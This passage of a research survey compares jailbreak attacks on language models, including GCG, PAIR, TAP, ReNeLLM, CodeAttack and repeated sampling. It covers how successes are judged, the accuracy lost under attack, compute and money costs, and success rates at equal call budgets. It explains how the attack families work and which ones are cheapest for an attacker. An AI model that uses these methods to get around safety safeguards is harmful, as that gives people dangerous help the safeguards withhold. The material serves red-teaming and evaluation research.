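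The guides also made different judges' scores more consistent. The variance between three language models was 0.008 with the guides and at least 0.043 with three other scoring systems, a reduction of more than 80%. The paper's headline figure of "at least 76.03%" matches a comparison with StrongREJECT's specificity rating alone. Consistent scores can still be wrong, but on 700 answers the paper's main judge agreed with two human experts 97% and 95% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time.

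### Invented answers

An answer can cover the expected points and still get the details wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations. In its examples, a model argues against what the user asked for, changes the topic, gives false information, or produces incoherent text.

Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, begins with the HarmBench classifier and runs further checks on the answers the classifier accepts. Depending on the request, these checks measure coherence, run the generated code in an isolated environment, or compare facts with expert-written reference answers. The table shows ASRs on Vicuna-7B for 100 requests that the team added or modified.

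| Attack | List of refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier | BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (one string for many requests) | 77% | 58% | 27% |
| PAIR | 74% | 50% | 28% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 59% | 30% |
| TAP | 69% | 29% | 20% |
| No attack | 34% | 12% | 10% |

BabyBLUE checks only answers that the classifier has accepted, so its ASR cannot be higher than the classifier's. The reductions in ASR also group false answers with incoherent and irrelevant ones, so they do not show how many answers were factually wrong.

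In a review of 200 answers, human experts judged 110 to be harmless. The HarmBench classifier had wrongly counted 40 of these as harmful, and BabyBLUE 11. Of the 90 harmful answers, the classifier missed 20 and BabyBLUE missed 22. BabyBLUE's extra checks therefore removed most of the false successes and lost few real ones.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer because of the jailbreak or because it couldn't have answered correctly anyway. To tell which, researchers need to know how well the same model answers without restrictions. This is difficult to measure for harmful requests, because few of them have an answer key and developers rarely release versions of their models without safeguards.

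Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP test set, 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from MATH. They gave some Llama 3.1 models a system prompt that banned the subject and fine-tuned others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics problems to mention bombs and similar subjects, which triggered the model's own safeguards. Before any attack, the models refused between 69.5% and 99.6% of the mathematics problems, depending on the model and method.

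The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost under the attack:

jailbreak tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy

Base accuracy is the share of questions that the unrestricted model answers correctly. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answers under the attack, so refusals do not affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems, so a tax of 91% would reduce its accuracy to about 8%.

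Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks:

- an added instruction in the system prompt to answer the banned questions
- fine-tuning that reverses the training to refuse
- many-shot prompting, which puts 50 to 200 example dialogues in the prompt
- GCG
- AutoDAN
- MultiJail
- PAIR
- TAP

Seven of these change the text and one changes the model's weights. None is decoding-based, so the study does not compare the two families.

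The tax varied widely between attacks. On the 70B model with the banning system prompt, PAIR had a tax of 91% on GSM8K, close to the study's highest of 92%. The added instruction did not affect accuracy, and fine-tuning and many-shot prompting barely did, which shows that making the model refuse had not damaged its underlying ability. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

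The tax had no clear relationship with the success rate. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on GSM8K but had very different taxes. Many-shot prompting preserved accuracy but got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. An attacker needs both a high success rate and a low tax. For example, an attack that gets answers to 99% of questions with 9% accuracy produces about 9 correct answers per 100 questions, while one that gets answers to 20% with 79% accuracy produces about 16.

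For most attacks, the tax was similarly high on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It also did not rise steadily with problem difficulty. On the hardest MATH problems, PAIR had a tax of more than 80%, and TAP and MultiJail more than 40%. But PAIR and TAP had their highest taxes on the much easier GSM8K problems.

Taxes on biology and mathematics are not directly comparable. The biology questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The 70B model's base accuracy on them was 79.2%, and falling to the level of guessing would be a tax of only

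(79.2 − 25) / 79.2 = 68%

The mathematics problems have no answer options to guess from, so the tax can come close to 100%.

Souly and colleagues had also found that jailbreaks can lower the quality of answers. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, using harmful requests, and on GPT-4o, using 171 ordinary exam questions. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so lower scores pointed to a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that most often avoided refusals on safety-trained models tended to lower the scores most. Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern, possibly because they tested fewer and different attacks.

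The two studies also differ on PAIR, which was one of the most effective attacks by StrongREJECT score but had the highest jailbreak tax in mathematics. Rewording may do less damage to an open-ended request than to a mathematics problem, in which every number matters. The StrongREJECT judge may also have rated some wrong answers as convincing. Neither study tested these explanations.

### Newer models and harder tasks

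Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 prompt-based jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

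The two studies tested different attacks, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that model size made little difference. The newer study left out attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, including PAIR and TAP, which had some of the highest jailbreak taxes. Much of the improvement came from Opus 4.5 decoding several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A stronger model may not be able to recover details that a rewritten request has left out.

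The studies also measure accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues calculate it over all questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while Nikolić and colleagues leave refusals out.

Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needed the most reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP biology, which needed the least. They call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five question sets. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model works through several steps by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some jailbreaks.

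### How each family could damage an answer

No published study appears to have measured the jailbreak tax of a decoding-based attack. The evidence on these attacks comes from judges' ratings and people reading the answers, so much of the explanation below is conjecture.

Prompt-based attacks can lower quality by changing the question. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling TAP's attacker model not to change the core of the question, but TAP still reduced accuracy on the hardest problems by more than 40%. Either the attacker model did not follow the instruction, or the added context was enough to disrupt the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt caused larger losses, with a correlation of 0.69. They suggest that a complicated prompt uses up reasoning capacity the model needs for the question, but they did not test this.

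Decoding-based attacks don't change the question, but a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the answer. Suppose each token independently has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens then avoids such mistakes with probability (1 − e)^n. For 500 tokens, this is 61% if e is 0.1% and 0.7% if e is 1%. The calculation exaggerates the damage, because real models can often recover from an odd word, but it shows why long instructions may suffer more than short answers.

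Measurements of the effect of temperature are mixed. In Beyer and colleagues' experiment, incoherence lowered the ASR above a temperature of about 1, and Nguyen and colleagues saw incoherent or unrelated answers from Llama 2 even at 0.8. But *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that, on most of the models tested, higher temperatures raised the ASR and often led to more specific harmful disclosures. It gives loss of coherence as a plausible reason why extra randomness can weaken attacks on smaller models.

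Attacks that steer token probabilities may reduce answer quality less than a high temperature does. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the steering fades as the answer grows, so the later text comes mostly from the target model. This could help explain the attack's high harm scores in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Those scores came from a reward model that did not check facts, so the steered answers may have been more harmful in tone without being more accurate.

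## How should speed and cost be measured?

Researchers measure the speed or cost of a jailbreak in running time, target calls (answers generated by the target model), tokens, passes through a network, FLOPs, money or hours of human work. Two attacks can rank in opposite orders on different measures. For example, GCG needs only one answer from the target model once its search is over, so it uses far fewer target calls than repeated sampling. But it uses far more FLOPs, because it runs hundreds of search steps before that answer.

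### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Running time | Differences in hardware and software, and delays at outside services |
| Target calls | The length of each answer and all the work between calls |
| Tokens | The size of the model that processes them |
| Forward and backward passes | The size of the model and the number of tokens in each pass |
| FLOPs | Memory limits, and whether the work can run in parallel |
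| Money | Anything the attacker gets free, and changes in price |
| Hours of expert work | Computation, and work that other people did earlier |

A count of passes can also leave out whole models, as Zhao and colleagues' figure for weak-to-strong jailbreaking does. Counting only calls to the target model leaves out most of GCG's computation, but the number of calls still matters for a hosted model because its developer can limit or monitor them.

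FLOPs are the easiest measure to compare across different kinds of attack, but calculating them requires the parameter count of every model involved, which companies rarely publish for closed models. FLOPs are also a poor guide to waiting time. An attacker with enough machines can generate 392 answers to the same request at once, whereas GCG steps must run in sequence because each starts from the previous step's string.

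### Counting FLOPs

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow an idea from computer security called the work factor, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. They estimate the FLOPs in one forward pass as

C = 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. Totals are in TFLOPs, and one TFLOP is a trillion operations.

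The team applied this to three prompt-based attacks. The template attack picks at random from a set of fixed disguises for the request. The other two are PAIR, with an attacker model of 7 billion parameters, and GCG. One step of each attack costs:

template step = 2 × N_M × L_gen + 2 × N_J × L_J

PAIR step = template step + 2 × N_A × L_A

GCG step = (128 + 3) × 2 × N_M × L_opt + 2 × N_M × L_gen + 2 × N_J × L_J

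N_M, N_J and N_A are the sizes of the target model, the judge and PAIR's attacker model. L_gen is the length of the target's answer, L_J is the length of the text the judge reads, and L_A is the length of the text the attacker model reads and writes. L_opt is the length of the request plus the appended string. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at each step, and the 3 covers the gradient calculation and some overhead.

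The formulas omit the compute the target model uses to process the prompt, which favours long templates. The handwritten templates that Chu and colleagues tested averaged 677 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 10.8 TFLOPs to process that many tokens, but only 4 TFLOPs to generate a 250-token answer.

The same accounting works for repeated sampling, although none of the three attacks is decoding-based. Each sample requires one generated answer, plus one judgement if judging is included. For an attack that steers token probabilities, the total would need another term for each helper model.

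### A worked example

Suppose the target model and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. The search text is 100 tokens long, an answer is 250 tokens, and the judge reads 2,000 tokens. Each token costs 2 × 8 billion FLOPs, or 0.016 TFLOPs, so:

- One step of GCG's search costs 131 × 100 × 0.016 = 209.6 TFLOPs.
- One answer costs 250 × 0.016 = 4 TFLOPs.
- One judgement costs 2,000 × 0.016 = 32 TFLOPs.

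The next table compares the 392 answers that Generation Exploitation originally drew for each request with a 500-step GCG search followed by one answer.

| Measure | GCG | 392 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | 1 | 392 |
| Tokens in the answers | 250 | 98,000 |
| Forward passes | about 64,000 | about 98,000 |
| Backward passes | 500 | 0 |
| TFLOPs without judging | about 105,000 | about 1,600 |
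| TFLOPs with judging | about 105,000 | about 14,000 |

GCG needs about 67 times as much computation as sampling if judging the answers is excluded. The ratio falls to about 7 when judging is included, because sampling has 392 answers to judge and GCG has one. Counting forward passes instead makes sampling appear to need more computation than GCG, because a pass that writes one token counts the same as a pass that reads a 100-token prompt.

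Judging should count toward an attack's compute and time only if the attacker needs the verdicts, not if researchers alone need them to calculate an ASR. PAIR needs a verdict at every step to guide its next revision. Someone who samples hundreds of answers also needs verdicts to find one that works. A judge with 1 billion parameters would reduce sampling's total to about 3,100 TFLOPs. A person would use no FLOPs but would need more than three hours to read 392 answers at 30 seconds each.

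An attacker can also stop at the first success. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the average number of answers drawn before success or the limit of 392 is

(1 − 0.99^392) / 0.01 ≈ 98

That takes about 3,500 TFLOPs including judging, a quarter of the full total. These figures measure only computation, so researchers need to relate them to the success rate.

### Risk against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost with risk-compute curves. They run an attack for a limited number of steps and stop early if the judge reports a success. For each limit, they plot the share of requests that have succeeded, which they call risk, against the average FLOPs spent per request. Attacks can then be compared by a single number, the average FLOPs per request at which risk first reaches 50%.

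The tests covered ten models on 200 HarmBench requests and 100 JailbreakBench requests, with up to ten steps per attack and ten random seeds. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B. These are some of the HarmBench results. The four Tulu 3 models are the base model and the versions produced by three successive stages of training: on example answers (SFT), on preferences between answers (DPO), and with automatically checked rewards (RLVR).

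| Target model | TFLOPs to 50% risk: GCG | PAIR | Templates | ASR after ten steps: GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
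| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

On the DPO model, GCG needed almost 13 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50% risk, and PAIR needed twice as much. But PAIR had the higher ASR after ten steps, so the attack that needs the least computation depends on the level of risk chosen. The totals are averages over all requests, including failures. Dividing by the share that succeeded gives the computation per success, about 1,000 TFLOPs for GCG at 50% risk.

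The comparison covers only the first ten steps of a GCG search, which usually runs for hundreds. Where GCG failed to reach 50% risk, a longer search might have succeeded using much more compute.

Safety training increased the computation needed for only some attacks. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR and the templates needed more computation against it than against the original model, but GCG reached 50% risk only on SafeRL. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and so gave little protection against GCG's unusual strings. The computation needed also varied by category of harm. When templates were used against SafeRL, the hardest category took about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk as the easiest.

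An attack stops at the first reported success, so a judge that wrongly reports one can make the attack seem to need less time and compute than it does. The judge in this study was given the rewritten prompt, not the base request. In one published example, PAIR started with a request about avoiding detection on a piracy site and ended with one about sharing open-source software. The judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

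The paper also reports average efficiency, which it defines as the area under the curve divided by the largest average cost. That formula gives an average risk with no unit, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, which is consistent with dividing by the largest cost twice. For example, if the curve for the templates on the Tulu 3 base model is approximated by a straight line from zero to 100% risk, the average risk is 0.5. Dividing that by 9.2 TFLOPs gives 0.054, close to the published 0.053.

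### What the published totals count

The published totals are lower than the formulas imply. At the average search length of 80 to 120 tokens that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, one step of GCG's search on an 8-billion-parameter model would take 168 to 252 TFLOPs, but the published total for GCG on the Tulu 3 base model is 59.3 TFLOPs.

Leaving out judging would not explain the gap, because the published 8.2 TFLOPs for templates must include some judging. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, even ten answers of 320 tokens would take only 3.2 TFLOPs. A single judgement would take about 32 TFLOPs at 2,000 tokens, so a total of 8.2 allows at most about 500 tokens per judgement. The appendix supports a shorter length than 2,000, since it reports that the team cut the request and answer to 2,500 characters in total before judging, or roughly 600 tokens of English.

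One possible explanation is that the stated lengths are in characters, although the paper describes them as token counts. English text has about four characters per token, so the true lengths would be a quarter of those stated. Using the lengths from the worked example, the formulas would then give these costs for one step:

| Attack and target model | Formula, lengths as tokens | Formula, lengths as characters | Published total |
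|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Tulu 3 8B base | 245.6 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| Templates, Tulu 3 8B base | 36.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Templates, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.3 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The match is close but does not prove the explanation. If the explanation is right, all the totals in the worked example fall to a quarter of their current values, and the ratios between the attacks stay the same.

Counting the judge's computation also affects the paper's conclusion about model size. Between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the computation needed for 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but gain little protection against templates. By their formulas, though, a GCG step takes 4.8 times as much computation on the larger model because the model is larger. A template step takes only 1.1 times as much, since most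 of its computation is the judge's, and the judge is the same size in both cases. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 4 for GCG and 2.5 for templates, comes from needing more steps. The larger model still gained more protection against GCG than against templates, but the difference is much smaller than the one between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases.

### Preparation and cost per request

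Some attacks need expensive preparation and then cost little to use. If preparation costs F, an attacker uses the result on n requests, and each request costs a further v, then

cost per request = F / n + v

A GCG search for a single request has to be repeated for each new request. Searching for one string that works on many requests takes more compute, because each candidate has to be tested on several of them. With 25 requests in the worked example, 500 steps would take about 2.6 million TFLOPs. Reusing the string would take less total compute than drawing 392 answers per request after about 1,700 requests, or after about 190 if judging the answers is included. This assumes that the string keeps working on new requests, which it often does not.

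Preparing an attack also takes less computation when the search runs on a smaller model. Each search step on a 0.5-billion-parameter model takes a sixteenth of the computation of a step on an 8-billion-parameter one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred strings from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 8B, the ASR was 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench. The ASR rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off, so extra search on the small model helped little.

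AdvPrompter, an attack that trains a language model to write strings for new requests, shows the same trade-off in running time. In tests by Chu and colleagues, it took 1,324 minutes to prepare and write prompts for 160 questions. Writing the prompts took about 40 of those minutes, or 15 seconds per question. Generation Exploitation needed no preparation and about 2.1 minutes per question. At these speeds, AdvPrompter would take less total time after about 680 questions, but its average ASR was half as high (34% against 68%).

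Writing the code for an attack is another one-off cost that most comparisons leave out. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read jailbreak papers and turn them into working code. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. On a sample of 12, it used 3.86 million tokens per attack. Of these, 3.24 million were cached, meaning the provider could reuse earlier processing and charge less for them.

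Simple attacks did not always take fewer tokens to build. Attacks that write a single prompt took an average of 4.41 million tokens, compared with 3.98 million for attacks that revise the prompt using the target's answers. Each average covers only three attacks. Fang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how complicated the code is and how much detail the papers leave out.

### Running times and token counts

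The running times from Chu and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, since the newest target models they tested date from 2024. The times are the published averages for all 160 questions.

| Attack | Minutes | Models in the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 338 | 8 |
| Generation Exploitation | 341 | 5 |
| DrAttack (splits the request into fragments) | 492 | 8 |
| LAA | 513 | 8 |
| COLD (searches for a prompt using gradients) | 578 | 5 |
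| AutoDAN | 699 | 5 |
| PAIR | 701 | 8 |
| TAP | 772 | 8 |
| AdvPrompter | 1,324 | 5 |
| GCG | 2,162 | 5 |

The averages for black-box attacks include three commercial models that the other attacks could not run on. LAA's average is much higher, at 686 minutes, on the five models that all the attacks shared.

Generation Exploitation was more than six times as fast as GCG, but it drew only 50 answers per question. At the same speed per answer, the original 392 answers would take 16.7 minutes per question, slightly longer than the 13.5 minutes for GCG's 500 steps, even though GCG needs about 67 times as many FLOPs in the worked example. This is probably because hardware is inefficient at generating one token at a time but can test many candidate strings together. Generating several answers in parallel would reduce sampling's time, so the result depends heavily on the software.

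In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took about 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), depending on model size. Ten steps of PAIR or templates took half an hour to an hour.

A useful token count includes everything that every model reads and writes during the attack, because the length of a single prompt can mislead. Chu and colleagues describe Generation Exploitation as having the shortest prompts, because it sends the unchanged question, which averages 14.8 tokens. But sending the question separately for each of 50 answers takes about 740 prompt tokens, more than sending a 677-token template once. If each answer is 250 tokens long, the answers would add another 12,500 tokens.

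Fang and colleagues compared attacks, all of them prompt-based, by success rate and average tokens per query. PAIR and GTA, an attack based on game-theory scenarios, had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, which rewrite the request or put it in a different format, had competitive success rates with far fewer tokens. Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, so the comparison shows performance in typical use rather than at equal token budgets.

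### Money and expert time

Measuring cost in money can combine computation, access fees and wages in one figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, the research organisation that runs the leaderboard, tested four leading models in July 2026. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

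Government testers often report the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Breaking the first model's safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

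The time also depends on the subject and the kind of access. Xander Davies of the same institute gives examples of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, also describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. These figures probably come from the same testing programme as the December report, so they don't independently confirm it. In a later test of GPT-5.5, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

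Expert time mostly counts as preparation, the F in the earlier formula. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, each further request may require generating only one answer, and anyone who learns the method can skip the search. Chu and colleagues gave fixed templates a running time of zero, which leaves out the hours people spent inventing them. The UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute result similarly leaves out the work of discovering the known method.

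The institute also sets a stricter standard for success than a single positive verdict from an automated judge. Its universal jailbreaks have to work on many requests and give answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours of expert work and 521 TFLOPs are therefore different kinds of effort that produced different results.

Expert time and computation can be compared in dollars by assuming a price for each. If an expert costs $100 an hour, seven hours cost $700. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 100 TFLOPs per second in practice, the 500-step GCG search in the worked example takes about 17 minutes and costs about 60 cents. The $700 would therefore pay for roughly 1,200 such searches. But GCG cannot search directly on a closed model, so computation cannot simply replace the expert.

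Developers also automate the search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searching for GPT-5.6, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents. At the assumed price, that would cost $1.4 million. This estimate covers a whole testing programme, so it isn't the cost of finding one jailbreak.

Expert time is probably a smaller part of the cost for decoding-based attacks. Most of them run on open-weight models, where the attacker controls the sampling and can switch off any separate monitoring system. An existing program can then run the attack, so the main cost is the computation for each request. In contrast, an attacker prompting a well-defended closed model may spend hours finding a prompt that works, though using it then costs almost nothing.

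## Which attacks come out ahead when budgets are equal?

ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which both disguise a request as another kind of task, did best in the broadest comparison with equal budgets, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The study allowed each of 11 black-box, prompt-based attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per request. The target models ran at temperature 0, so the study includes no decoding-based attack. The main evidence on sampling comes from Beyer and colleagues, who compared attacks at equal FLOPs and found that prompt search and repeated sampling work well together.

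### A budget of target calls

He and colleagues measure the budget in calls to the target model because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit these calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Two attacks that use equal FLOPs can make very different numbers of calls.

The study counts calls to the attacker model separately from calls to the target. An attacker can run a small model on their own computer as often as they like, and the target's provider never sees those calls. Adding the two counts would give a free, private call the same weight as one that could get an account banned.

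The ASR at budget B is the share of requests for which at least one of the first B answers succeeds. This is best-of-K ASR with K = B, except that the prompt can change between calls. Plotting it for every budget from 1 to 100 shows how quickly an attack gains successes. Refusals, blocked answers and practice runs all count toward the budget, and a batch of ten answers counts as ten calls.

An attack stops at its first success. The average number of target calls is

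average target calls = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

where cᵢ is the number of calls up to the first success on request i, or B if there was none. If an attack succeeds on one request at call 2 and on another at call 10, and fails on a third, the average at B = 100 is (2 + 10 + 100) / 3, or about 37.

Failures therefore raise the average a lot. To find the average for successful requests alone, subtract the calls spent on failures:

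calls per successful request = (average target calls − B × (1 − ASR)) / ASR

On GPT-4o, Best-of-N had an ASR of 54.5% and averaged 64.2 calls, which gives about 34 calls per successful request. TAP had an ASR of 85.0% and averaged 27.5 calls, which gives about 15 calls per successful request.

### Results after up to 100 calls

The main test used 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task, and CipherChat encodes it. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies, and Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of varied prompts.

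| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average ASR | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed templates* | | | | | | | |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat (5 encodings) | 84.5% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | – |
| DeepInception (8 templates) | 56.5% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 24.1% | – |
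| *Random variation* | | | | | | | |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| *With an attacker model* | | | | | | | |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 89.5% | 38.5% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
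| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 82.5% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |

The average ASR is 67.8% for the templates, 81.3% for Best-of-N and 61.3% for the attacks that use an attacker model. On 100 JailbreakBench requests, the averages are 68.3%, 78.6% and 63.9%, respectively. But the best and worst attacks within a group differ by about 70 percentage points, so the group average is a poor predictor of any one attack's ASR.

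The templates needed at most eight calls, because repeating a fixed prompt at temperature 0 would add almost nothing. With five calls on JailbreakBench, the average success rate was 83.8% for ReNeLLM, 82.4% for CipherChat, 36.4% for TAP and 27.2% for Best-of-N. CodeAttack reached 91.2% with eight calls, about twice TAP's 45.2% with ten.

A lenient judge probably doesn't explain CodeAttack's result. On JailbreakBench, He and colleagues also judged the attack with GPT-4o and counted only the highest score as a success. Under this stricter test, CodeAttack's ASR fell from 89% to 86% on gpt-oss-20b and from 82% to 76% on gpt-oss-120b.

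Even with no sampling randomness in the target models, Best-of-N's random changes to the letters were enough to produce many successes.

How strong an attack looks depends partly on the target model. TAP's ASR was 94.5% on Llama 3.1 70B but 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b, while ReNeLLM's was nearly the same on both. AutoDAN-Turbo chooses its next strategy based on the target's last answer, and He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' refusals are so uniform that they provide little information for that choice. The same could be true for TAP and PAIR. On GPT-4o, both TAP and PAIR beat Best-of-N.

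Some attacks may be stronger than their scores in the table. The attacker model has only 7 billion parameters, and replacing it with Mistral-7B raised AutoDAN's average from 27.7% to 49.0%. AutoDAN also normally uses the target model's loss, which the black-box rules don't allow. Rainbow Teaming's 0% on gpt-oss-120b with HarmBench is hard to explain, since it reached 47% on the same model with JailbreakBench. Without the 0%, its HarmBench average would be 82.4%.

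### How the budget changes the ranking

With five calls per request on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N (60.5% vs. 43.5%). With 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead (96.0% vs. 91.5%). The same reversal appears in the JailbreakBench averages over all five models.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
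| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 54.4% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.2% | 39.8% |

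PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100, so whether it beats Best-of-N depends on the budget a study uses. The ranking probably changes because PAIR and TAP learn from the first few answers but then keep revising similar prompts, while each random change in Best-of-N is a fresh attempt.

Small gaps in these tables may be noise. He and colleagues recalculated the HarmBench curves for two models on 2,000 random resamples of the requests. The overall pattern held, but some attacks had overlapping confidence intervals. Resampling the requests doesn't measure how much the results would change if the attacks ran again. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, so the differences between its results in the Qwen and Mistral tables give a rough idea of that variation. Its HarmBench average is 81.3% in one and 78.4% in the other, and the difference on gpt-oss-20b is 6.5 points. On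 Llama 3.1 8B, TAP's deficit of 4.5 points after 100 calls is smaller than that, but its lead of 17 points after five calls is much larger.

### Calls to the attacker model

ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it does more work beforehand. It rewrites a request, uses a filter to check whether the new version is still harmful, and rewrites it again if not. The table shows what four attacks needed to reach an ASR of 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with JailbreakBench.

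| Attack | Target calls allowed | Average attacker-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |

An attacker who worries about being banned would choose ReNeLLM, and one who pays for the attacker model might prefer PAIR. Best-of-N and the templates need no attacker model. Neither column includes calls to ReNeLLM's filter, so ReNeLLM makes more calls in total than the table shows.

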